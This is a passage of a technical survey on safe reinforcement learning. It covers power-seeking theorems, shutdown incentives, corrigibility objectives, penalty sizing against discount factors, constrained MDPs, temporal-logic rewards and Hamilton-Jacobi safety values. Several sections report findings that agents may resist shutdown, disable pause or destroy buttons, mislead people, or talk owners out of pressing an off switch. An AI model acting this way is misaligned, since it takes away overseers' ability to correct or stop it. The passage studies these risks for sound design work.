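Some of the results hold for every γ between 0 and 1, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including how many steps everything takes. The more widely applicable results, including the one about shutdown, are for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent ignores any reward it loses on the way to where it ends up. By continuity, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but Turner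 and colleagues did not show that such actions also tend to be optimal there, and left that to future work.

A shorter horizon can reverse the choice. Suppose "off" is one step away and gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while another state is ten steps away and gives 1 per step, with no reward along the way. The agent chooses shutdown if γ is below about 0.93 and avoids it otherwise.

#### Objections

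Designers choose reward functions deliberately, not by shuffling values among states. The gate's actual reward is one of the two assignments out of six that send the robot into the Yard, so a prediction based on what most rewards favor would have been wrong. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

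The theorems also assume optimal policies and finite environments that the agent fully observes, but trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the main conclusions carry over. The shutdown theorem describes where an agent ends up, not which actions it takes on the way. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to a state with more power is a detour for most reward functions.

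The last gap matters most for deciding whose options to protect. Power here means an agent's control over its environment, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking it takes power away from others. A robot can keep both the Dock and the Yard within reach without harming anyone, but it might harm others if it does so by holding the only key to the gate.

These objections are little reassurance to a designer who rewards an agent for its own reachability, because that reward favors keeping options open by construction. The theorems are about whether an arbitrary reward happens to do so.

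### Measuring people's options instead

One alternative is to reward the agent for the options that people have. An early measure of options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can convey about the resulting state. In a deterministic environment, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can choose to reach. The robot's one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the Hall and 0 bits in the Yard.

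Empowerment depends on how many states are reachable, not on which ones, so Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent could replace one object with another, destroying the first, and keep the same score. Empowerment is also hard to compute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two approximations from work on assisting a single person. Du and others (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random, and Myers and others (2024) used learned representations of states. Turner, Smith and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, agents that maximized a person's empowerment were helpful, while agents that minimized it acted as adversaries.

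Heitzig and Potham replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each person and each possible goal g, the robot estimates V(s, g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. The person's power in bits is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

With ζ above 1, reliable options count for more. If ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total gives log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The robot does not try to guess what anybody wants.

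In the gate example, suppose the owner might want the robot to be at the Dock, in the Hall or in the Yard at some later time. If the robot goes where the owner asks, the owner has 1.58 bits while the robot is in the Hall and 0 bits once it has crossed the gate. If the robot ignores the owner and always works in the Hall, the owner has 0 bits even though the robot could still go anywhere. So the measure gives the robot a reason both to stay recoverable and to obey.

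The robot adds up power across people in a way that protects those with the least. In the recommended version, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least one bit of power. The robot also assumes that people make mistakes and that they cautiously expect the worst action it has not ruled out. The second assumption gives it a reason to make commitments, such as labeling its buttons. In a simple model where people make errors 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before carrying out a command.

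Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. The robot had no task and did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior, but the test used only one simulated person and a table of values, so it provides little evidence of how the objective would work with real people.

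Heitzig and Potham find that a robot that maximizes human power and can disable its own buttons will generally leave its pause button working but disable its destroy button, because people lose its help if they destroy it. It keeps the destroy button working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to use it. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too. It may also give people false beliefs about one another where this would increase their overall power. Rewarding the robot for preserving people's options instead of its own therefore doesn't remove its incentive to resist shutdown, because people lose options when it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the method.

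### A separate objective for the off switch

If the off switch is only one option among many, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead makes access to the switch a separate objective with priority over the task. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that does not resist correction.)

The requirement is again about what could happen. Rewarding the agent for every step on which nobody presses the switch would encourage it to block the switch, while rewarding it when the switch is pressed would encourage it to press the switch itself. Rewarding it for people's ability to press the switch encourages neither, provided that people still count as having access after someone has pressed it. Otherwise the agent would gain by delaying them. In the definition of reachability, the best policy must be the person's best policy,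 given what the agent does.

A single reward cannot rank every pair of policies by a strict order of priority, but it can often make the right policy optimal. In the gate example at γ = 0.9, no policy can get a return above 10 from work, so a one-off penalty above 10, applied when people lose access to the switch, outweighs anything the robot could gain by disabling it then. If the robot needs several steps to reach the switch, discounting reduces the penalty and the later rewards by the same factor, so the same penalty is still enough.

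Access to the switch does not guarantee that anyone will use it when they should. An agent could leave the switch in plain view and persuade its owner that there is no reason to press it.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructs a safety layer that offsets an agent's incentive to resist when authorized people change its goals. He uses a mathematical model of these agents to prove that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile worlds. The agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile world, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how an agent could fail gracefully after such an attack.

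## How the discount factor and horizon change what a penalty enforces

In the gate example, a one-off penalty of 10 protected the off switch because no policy can earn more than 10 from work at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100, so the same penalty may be too small. Raising γ can therefore make a fixed penalty less effective. In other tasks, raising γ makes a penalty unnecessary. The effect depends on when the penalty arrives and what the agent can earn afterward.

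### A single penalty against a lasting gain

Without a penalty, the Yard's extra 0.2 per step makes crossing the gate worth 0.2/(1−γ) more than staying in the Hall. Suppose the designer subtracts p once, on the step when the robot crosses. The robot stays in the Hall only if

p > 0.2/(1−γ)

If the designer subtracts c on the crossing step and on every step after it, the discounted penalties add up to c/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the condition becomes c > 0.2 regardless of γ.

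The same difference appears when the penalty is relative reachability with weight β. If γ_r = 1, the unweighted penalty for crossing is 2/3. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs this penalty once, so β has to exceed 0.3/(1−γ). With the inaction baseline, the robot incurs it on every step it spends in the Yard, so any β above 0.3 is enough.

| γ | One-off penalty must exceed | Per-step penalty must exceed | β must exceed, stepwise baseline | β must exceed, inaction baseline |
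|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 0.2 | 300 | 0.3 |

If the penalties start one step later, when the robot is already in the Yard, every threshold rises by a factor of 1/γ. This is why the one-off threshold at γ = 0.9 was 2.2 in earlier sections.

The robot can't get around a sufficient penalty by waiting. If it works in the Hall for k steps and then crosses, its return is

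0.8/(1−γ) + γᵏ [0.2/(1−γ) − p]

Waiting shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so it never changes which of them is larger.

Raising γ can make a one-off penalty too small to enforce a constraint. Suppose p = 5 keeps the robot from going through the gate at γ = 0.95, where the threshold is 4. If the designer later raises γ to 0.99 so that the robot plans further ahead, the threshold rises to 20 and the robot goes through the gate. To avoid this while keeping a one-off penalty, the designer can choose the per-step penalty c first and set p = c/(1−γ), so that p rises with γ.

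Krakovna and colleagues liked the stepwise baseline partly because it penalizes each transition once, when the agent gets the reward for that transition. The penalty and reward do coincide in their Vase environment, where the agent receives a single reward of 50 for saving the vase, but not at the gate, where the agent is penalized once and keeps receiving the extra reward. The highest penalty weight they tried was 300, which at γ = 0.999 would leave the gate robot exactly indifferent. The inaction baseline avoids this problem by applying the penalty repeatedly, but that repeated penalty also led the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

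Inaction rollouts don't restore the missing factor of 1/(1−γ), even though they compare two whole futures. Krakovna and colleagues multiply each rollout by 1−γ so that the weights on its steps add up to 1, which keeps the penalty for crossing at 2/3. Without this scaling, the penalty would be (2/3)/(1−γ), and a β above 0.3 would be enough to deter crossing at every γ.

Turner and colleagues' scaling has a similar effect on attainable utility. With the three auxiliary rewards used earlier, crossing changes the robot's abilities by a total of 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99, if the auxiliary tasks use the same γ. Without the scaling, a weight of about 0.1 would be enough in both cases. Dividing by the scale turns these totals into 0.69 and 0.67, which no longer grow with the horizon as the task reward does, so λ has to rise from 2.9 to about 30.

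### When the harm comes later

Suppose the Hall also has a chute. A robot that enters it earns 1 per step for 20 steps. It then fails, receives the penalty p and earns nothing more. Working in the Hall still earns 0.8 per step forever. The robot stays out of the chute if

(1−γ²⁰)/(1−γ) − γ²⁰p < 0.8/(1−γ)

which gives p > (0.2/γ²⁰ − 1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, the penalty has to be about 420,000. At γ = 0.9 it has to be 6.5, and at γ = 0.99 no penalty is needed.

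A longer horizon helps here because the robot gives more weight both to the penalty 20 steps away and to the Hall's rewards after step 20, which it loses by entering the chute. Above γ = 0.923, the lost rewards are enough by themselves to keep the robot out of the chute. Neither effect applies at the gate, because the penalty arrives immediately and the robot loses no reward by crossing. A longer horizon there only increases the total value of the Yard's extra 0.2.

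Many real cases combine the two. Suppose the robot crosses the gate, keeps earning 1 per step in the Yard, and receives a one-off penalty when an inspector notices 20 steps later. The penalty must then exceed 0.2/((1−γ)γ²⁰).

| γ | Gate: penalty at once, reward continues | Chute: penalty after 20 steps, reward ends | Inspector: penalty after 20 steps, reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 420,000 | 420,000 |
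| 0.9 | 2 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 20 | none needed | 24 |
| 0.999 | 200 | none needed | 204 |

With the inspector, the required penalty falls and then rises as γ increases. It is lowest, at about 11, when γ is 20/21, or roughly 0.95. A penalty of 20 keeps the robot in the Hall when γ is between about 0.885 and 0.987. Below that range, discounting makes the inspector's penalty too small to deter the robot, and above it, the Yard's discounted reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

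Even when failure ends all reward, a very long horizon can raise the required penalty again if safe behavior earns negative reward. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where the reward is 0. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time as it falls and then breaks. In their plots, driving the length of the shelf takes five units of time and the fall takes one. They discount by e^(−t/τ), where τ acts as the horizon. For a robot at the near edge, their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10. With no discounting, the threshold approaches 6, which is the 5 that the robot loses by driving to the far end plus the 1 that it would gain by falling.

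#### What the finite-penalty theorem allows

These results are consistent with Massiani and colleagues' theorem, which states that for a given γ some finite penalty is enough. The gate's threshold is finite at every γ below 1, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single penalty works for every such γ. The theorem doesn't require one, because it allows the penalty to depend on γ.

The basic theorem also assumes that failure ends all reward, as in the chute. At the gate, the robot keeps earning reward after a failure, and the penalty has to offset it. If each reward is at most 1, this later reward can total as much as 1/(1−γ), the same factor that makes the gate's threshold grow.

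Thomas and colleagues' per-step penalty works better when γ is close to 1, because their condition, C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max, has no factor of 1/(1−γ). As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes C > −r_min, so any positive C is enough if task rewards are never negative. For the chute, with 0.8 as the lowest safe reward and H = 20, C must exceed about 210,000 at γ = 0.5 but only about 0.65 at γ = 0.9. Whatever form the penalty takes, the agent still has to look far enough ahead to see a delayed failure.

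Zeitler and colleagues use a one-off penalty that allows for both effects at once:

r_max / ((1−γ)γᵀ)

where T is the maximum length of an episode. No policy can earn more than r_max/(1−γ), and a penalty that arrives by step T keeps at least γᵀ of its weight, so the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain. For T = 1,000 and r_max = 1, the formula gives about 2.3 million at γ = 0.99, 2,700 at γ = 0.999 and 11,000 at γ = 0.9999. An engineer who shortens the horizon to make learning easier may therefore need a penalty hundreds of times larger.

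Zeitler and colleagues tested this penalty in three simulated tasks in which aircraft had to follow a leader, keep a safe distance and reach a target region. The aircraft earned 1 for each step on which they used an experimental controller. The researchers trained policies with two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, and reported the policy from each that succeeded most often. The best PPO policy met every requirement in all episodes of all three tasks. The best soft actor-critic policy did so in two tasks. In the third, where two aircraft had to take turns in the target region, it collected the full task reward but never went near the target. Both algorithms used the same penalty size, so a sufficient penalty did not ensure that the learner found a compliant policy. The researchers suspect that soft actor-critic explored too little.

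### Episodes that end

Many training environments stop after a fixed number of steps and do not discount rewards. With k steps left, an agent gains 0.2k by crossing the gate, so a one-off penalty must exceed 0.2k to deter it. With discounting, the threshold has the same form, with the rough horizon 1/(1−γ) in place of k.

A penalty of 5 therefore fails whenever more than 25 steps remain. In a 100-step episode that starts in the Hall, the robot crosses immediately and earns 95, while working in the Hall would earn 80. With only 20 steps left, it would stay, because crossing would gain 4 and lose 5. The penalty keeps the Dock reachable only near the end of the episode, when losing access to it matters least to someone who wants the robot back soon. A per-step penalty above 0.2 works however many steps are left.

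Short test episodes can hide this problem. Krakovna and colleagues' Vase episodes lasted 20 steps. A designer who tried p = 5 at the gate in episodes of that length would see the robot stay in the Hall every time. After retraining in 1,000-step episodes, the robot could gain 200 by crossing.

Because the best action depends on how much time is left, the agent also needs to know the time. Otherwise, it has to treat the first step and the last in the same way. Zeitler and colleagues added the elapsed time to their aircraft's observations. They acknowledge that this is unusual, since a policy that depends on the time may not carry over to other times, but their aircraft had to reach the target before a deadline.

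#### Failure after the last step

A delayed penalty can also come after the episode ends. In a 100-step episode, the robot can work in the Hall for 80 steps and spend the last 20 in the chute. It earns 84 instead of the 80 it would earn by staying in the Hall, and the episode ends just before the penalty arrives, with the robot in a state from which it is certain to fail. Raising the penalty has no effect because the robot never receives it.

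The same problem arises in model-predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Massiani and colleagues note that enforcing a constraint only along the planned steps does not guarantee safety, and that the choice of terminal constraint, which restricts where a plan may end, is important. If every plan had to end in the Dock or the Hall, the robot could not finish in the chute. A penalty for ending an episode outside the viability kernel would have the same effect, but the designer would have to know the kernel, or at least some safe part of it.

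The other remedy is to look further ahead. Thomas and colleagues recommend that an agent simulate at least as many steps as an unavoidable failure can take to occur, though this number is usually unknown. A very long simulation is safer in principle, but small errors in the learned model build up because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. In their experiments, 10 steps worked slightly better than 5. Neither simulation would reach a failure 20 steps away, so the agent would have to rely on its estimate of the value of the last simulated state.

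Ending the episode can also be useful when a requirement concerns what happens infinitely often, which no finite episode can show. In the task where two aircraft had to keep taking turns in the target region, Zeitler and colleagues moved the episode to a success state with a fixed probability each time both aircraft had visited. More visits give the pair more chances to succeed, so the agents have a reason to visit as often as possible, and the episode can still stop at a set time.

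### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A designer who doesn't want the result to depend on γ can remove discounting and judge the robot by its average reward per step over an unlimited time. If the robot crosses the gate and incurs the penalty p once, its average over N steps is (N − p)/N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Working in the Hall averages only 0.8, so the robot crosses under any finite one-off penalty. With a penalty of a million, crossing takes five million steps to match the total reward from working in the Hall, but this delay doesn't change the long-run average.

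A per-step penalty c reduces the average in the Yard to 1 − c, so the threshold is still 0.2. In the chute, the average falls to 0 because the reward stops after 20 steps, so the robot stays out even without a penalty. But if working in the Hall had a negative reward, the chute's average of 0 would be better than the average from working, and no one-off penalty for failure could change that.

The long-run average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite number of steps, so a robot that crosses now and one that crosses after a million steps have the same average. David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962, which *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some β₀ below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor between β₀ and 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

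For the gate with a one-off penalty, crossing is optimal whenever γ is above 1 − 0.2/p. This boundary is 0.99 for a penalty of 20 and 0.9998 for a penalty of 1,000. A larger penalty moves the boundary closer to 1, but it always stays below 1. For γ close enough to 1, the recurring gain from crossing therefore outweighs any finite penalty, which makes crossing immediately Blackwell optimal. If the Yard gave the same reward of 0.8 as the Hall, any one-off penalty above zero would make staying better at every γ, and so Blackwell optimal, although the two policies would still have the same average reward.

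The existence proof, described in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), also explains the pattern in the inspector example. The return of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns of two policies can change order only finitely many times as γ varies. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many segments, and one policy is best throughout each. With a penalty of 20 and an inspector who comes after 20 steps, there are three segments, and the robot crosses in the first and the last.

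#### How close to 1 is close enough

The Blackwell threshold is the discount factor γ above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. A designer who knew the threshold could choose a larger γ and use ordinary discounted methods, but the threshold can be extremely close to 1. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, earlier researchers constructed problems with random transitions and n states in which the horizon 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps. For 60 states, that is about a million steps. Even without randomness, the necessary horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n.

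These constructions are worst cases, but they matter because the computing time of many discounted methods grows with 1/(1−γ). Allamigeon and colleagues also say that no polynomial-time method is known for computing Blackwell optimal policies. They improve the known bounds on the threshold, using the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. The bounds require integer rewards and rational probabilities with a known denominator. No bound exists without such assumptions, and an agent that learns from experience does not know the denominator.

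For deterministic problems, there is a simpler limit when the designer cares only about average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is always long enough for discounted and average-reward agents to agree, where W is the size of the largest reward when all rewards are whole numbers. At the gate with a penalty of 20, multiplying every reward by 5 makes them whole numbers, and the reward for crossing becomes −95. With n = 3, the limit is 20,520 steps, while the robot switches at a horizon of 100. The limit is loose, but it grows in proportion to W, which is set here by the penalty, so a larger penalty may require a longer horizon.

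At the gate, the designer wants a discount factor below the threshold, because that keeps the robot in the Hall. In other tasks, the behavior the designer wants appears only above the threshold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the responses of language models that reason before they answer. The paper aims for Blackwell optimality because a Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest responses among those most likely to be correct. With a lower γ, the optimal policy may sacrifice accuracy for speed. For example, if a quick answer is right 90 per cent of the time and one more step makes it certain to be right, the extra step is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.9.

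### Discounted rewards for temporal-logic goals

The same problem arises when a program translates a temporal-logic formula into a reward. Such formulas have no discount factor, so "eventually home" is as true of a run that gets home after a million steps as of one that gets home after a single step. The usual learning algorithms maximize a discounted sum of rewards, so the translation has to make maximizing that sum agree with satisfying the formula.

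Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first solution for ω-regular objectives that works without a model of the environment. These objectives are a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express. The method converts the requirement into the problem of reaching a target with certainty, which off-the-shelf algorithms can learn to solve. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed another scheme for LTL in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods have one or more adjustable settings, such as a discount factor. The learned policy becomes optimal for the original formula only as these settings approach a limit, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) explain in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement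 Learning for LTL Objectives*.

How close the setting has to be depends on the environment. Suppose the robot is stuck in the Yard and has to get home, with a reward of 1 on arrival. It can try a lock that opens with probability p on each try, or jump a ditch in one step, with a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck for good. The formula "eventually home" favors the lock for any p above zero, since the robot can keep trying. Under discounting, the two options are worth

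pγ/(1 − (1−p)γ) for the lock, and 0.5γ for the ditch.

The robot chooses the lock only if γ is above (1−2p)/(1−p). This threshold is 0.889 when p is 0.1, 0.990 when p is 0.01 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. For any γ the designer picks in advance, a stiff enough lock will make the robot jump.

Some schemes avoid part of this problem by discounting only at certain moments. Suppose each visit to the Dock earns 0.01 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.99, while other steps don't discount at all. A robot that keeps visiting forever collects a total of 1, however long it takes between visits. But a robot that visits 500 times, then crosses the gate and never returns, collects 0.993. It still violates "always eventually home", as does a robot that never visits. The discount factor at the Dock also has to be close to 1 for the rewards to distinguish long-run behavior from a good start.

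Setting the discount to 1 elsewhere also causes a computational problem. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) shows that the equation for the values may then have several solutions. In the Yard, the equation only sets the value equal to itself, so any value satisfies it, as with reachability scores at γ_r = 1. The paper proves that the solution is unique if the program sets the value to 0 in every group of states that the agent can't leave and in which it fails the requirement. The program first has to identify those groups, which again requires knowing where the one-way gates are.

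#### What no amount of experience can guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can't learn p and then choose γ accordingly with a guarantee of success. The guarantee they consider is that the algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC): after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities, its policy should be within ε of the best, with probability at least 1−δ. They show that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula.

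Their proof uses two environments that an agent can hardly tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess. To be right with probability 1−δ, it needs at least

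log(2δ)/log(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples when p is 0.1, 161 when p is 0.01 and 1,609 when p is 0.001. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit.

Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this example, including Bozkurt and colleagues'. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. In every case the algorithms eventually succeeded but needed many more samples as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell from the number of samples how close an algorithm is to finding such a policy.

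The theorem covers "always stay in a recoverable state", because no finite number of steps can confirm "always". The Yard is recoverable if its lock opens once in a million tries and the robot can keep trying, but not if the lock never opens. After a thousand failed tries, the two locks look the same. "Stay in a recoverable state for the next 100 steps" meets Yang and colleagues' condition if the designer has already labeled the recoverable states.

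In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur and colleagues (2023) trace the difficulty to how sensitive undiscounted goals are to small changes in the transition probabilities. If the chance of opening the lock rises from 0 to 0.0001 per try, the robot's chance of eventually getting home jumps from 0 to 1, but its discounted score with γ = 0.99 rises only from 0 to about 0.01. Alur and colleagues therefore build discounting into the logic and prove that a PAC algorithm exists for the resulting formulas. The guarantee applies to the discounted formula, under which a way home that takes 10,000 tries scores almost nothing. This formula may suit a designer who needs the robot back this week better than one that only requires it to return eventually.

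Extra knowledge can also restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues point to earlier algorithms that work if the designer can specify the smallest transition probability in the environment, or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Another approach drops the fixed accuracy requirement. The algorithm runs for a set time and then gives a bound on how far its policy could be from the best, although that bound may be too loose to rule out the worst possible policy.

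#### Raising γ as the agent learns

More recent work uses average rewards instead of discounted ones. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) converts these objectives into average-reward problems without changing which policies are optimal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) presents model-free learning for continuing tasks, which have no resets or episodes. An average reward suits goals such as "visit the Dock again and again" because one early visit doesn't affect the average. By the same arithmetic as in the gate example, a designer who adds a penalty to such a reward has to apply it on every step.

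The 2024 paper also shows how to learn an average-reward policy without knowing how high γ has to be. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, raising γ and the required accuracy each time. Since a high enough γ exists for every finite environment, the series eventually passes it, and the policies converge to an optimal one. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so someone who stops the algorithm after a finite time can't be sure that γ was high enough.

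## Constraints kept apart from the reward

A designer who does not want to recalculate a penalty every time γ changes can leave the reward alone and state the limit separately. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost c as well as a reward r. The agent has to

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the budget. At the gate, the cost could be 1 on the step when the robot crosses and 0 on all others.

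Researchers first solved such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, as Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recount in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*. The learner trains on the reward r − μc, where the multiplier μ is a price for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program compares the average discounted cost C with the budget and adjusts the price, using a step size η:

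μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

The multiplier is therefore a one-off penalty whose size the program finds, so the designer doesn't have to calculate it first. If the budget is 0, μ rises until the robot stops crossing, which happens once μ passes 0.2/(1−γ). This threshold is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99.

A multiplier can also handle budgets that a fixed penalty can't. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, one optimal policy crosses immediately with probability 0.5 and has a return of 9. No fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimal one, for the same reason as in the earlier two-action example. With a multiplier, the penalty hovers around 2, and the robot crosses in one round of training and stays in the next. Averaged over the rounds, the cost is 0.5 and the return is 9. But each round's policy either always crosses or never does, so the designer has to pick one of these policies at random for each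 run to get the intended result.

With a budget of 0, μ can never fall because C is never negative. Every crossing during exploration therefore raises μ permanently, and the agent may end up as overcautious as it would under an oversized fixed penalty.

### What a budget permits

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the budget is 0.1. A crossing that is certain to happen on step k counts for 0.99ᵏ against the budget, and this amount drops below 0.1 at step 230. From then on, the robot may cross with certainty and still meet the constraint.

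| Plan, starting in the Hall | Discounted cost | Chance of ever crossing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| Cross at once with a 10% chance, otherwise work forever | 0.1 | 10% | 82 |
| Work for 230 steps, then cross | 0.099 | 100% | 82 |

The last two plans are almost equally good under this constraint, because delay shrinks the cost and the gain from crossing by the same factor. Someone who wants the robot back next month would find them very different. Discounted cost is the right measure if a recall comes at random, with a 1 per cent chance on every step, as Moldovan and Abbeel model it. The discounted cost then equals the chance that the robot crosses before anyone recalls it.

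To limit the chance of *ever* entering a hazard, the designer can add a variable to the state. Chow and others (2017) limited the chance of a large total cost this way, using a variable that tracks how much of the allowance is left. For a single hazard, a flag is enough, set to 0 until the agent first enters the hazard and 1 from then on. The cost is 1 on the step when the flag changes and 0 on all others. The undiscounted total is then 1 in every run that enters the hazard and 0 in every other run, so its average is the probability of ever entering. Without the flag, a cost of 1 for each step in a puddle would have the same average total for a 1 per cent chance of standing in it for ten steps as for a 10 per cent chance of standing in it for one.

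The gate robot doesn't need the flag because it can cross only once, but it still needs the undiscounted total. A program that discounts everything by γ can get the same total by dividing the cost at step t by γᵗ, if the state includes the time. A 10 per cent limit on this probability still allows the second plan in the table but rules out the third.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the probability of reaching unsafe states by using a shield to restrict the agent's actions. The guarantee holds throughout learning, not only for the finished policy. The method requires a finite set of states and advance knowledge of the dynamics that matter for safety, much like the return calculations that start from a map.

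### The safety value

Instead of adding up costs, a designer can look at the worst moment of a run. Let the margin l(s) be a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) set out in the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, is the largest worst margin that any policy can achieve:

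V(s) = max over π of min over t of l(s_t)

If V(s) is negative, every policy starting from s leads to failure. Otherwise some policy avoids failure forever, so the states where V is zero or more make up the viability kernel.

If the margin for the robot whose battery lasts 100 steps in the Yard is 1 while it has charge and −1 once the battery is flat, then V is 1 at the Dock and in the Hall, and −1 in the Yard from the first step. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for a flat battery had to be about 84,000 to keep this robot in the Hall. The safety value rules out the crossing however large the reward in the Yard is, because it doesn't depend on the reward or the task discount. The designer also has to label only the flat battery, and the calculation finds the edge of the kernel.

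A safety filter can then enforce the constraint while the robot pursues its ordinary reward. The filter lets the task policy act until an action would lead to a negative V, then substitutes the action that keeps V highest. If V is exact and the map is deterministic, this blocks only the actions that leave the kernel, so the best safe policy for the task remains available. Wang and colleagues warn that such a filter can make a machine's motion erratic when the task policy keeps steering towards the boundary.

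In the original gate example, nothing in the Yard is a failure, so the return requirement takes two calculations. The first uses a margin that is positive at the Dock and negative elsewhere, and computes the best margin the robot could ever reach from each state. That result is positive wherever the robot can get home. The second calculation uses it as the margin l in the safety value. The final value is positive only where the robot can stay forever in states from which it can get home, which is the formula AG EF home.

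On a deterministic map, the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Control engineers call the continuous-time version Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation it uses, and solve it on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Wang and colleagues recommend the grid for small systems with known equations and reinforcement learning for systems that the designer can only study by trying them out.

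### Discounting that makes distant failures look safe

A learning algorithm cannot safely use this equation as it stands. Like the recursion for reachability at γ_r = 1, it can have more than one solution, so a learner that starts with a bad estimate may never correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a safety discount γ_s below 1. In the form that Hsu and colleagues restate, the update is

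V(s) = (1−γ_s) l(s) + γ_s min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

One can read γ_s as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1−γ_s it stops, and only the current margin counts. With this discount, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ_s, a property called contraction, so the updates converge to a unique solution from any starting estimate. The method is still in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds on such a discounted operator, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for random transitions and an opponent that disturbs the system.

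But the solution is no longer the safety value. Suppose the margin is 1 until a certain failure k steps away, where it becomes −1 and stays there. At the failure V is −1, and each step further back gives V_k = (1−γ_s) + γ_s V_{k−1}, which works out to

V_k = 1 − 2γ_sᵏ

This is positive as soon as γ_sᵏ falls below one half, even though the failure is certain.

| γ_s | A certain failure looks safe from | Rounds of updates that guarantee a tenfold cut in error |
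|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away | 22 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away | 230 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away | 2,302 |
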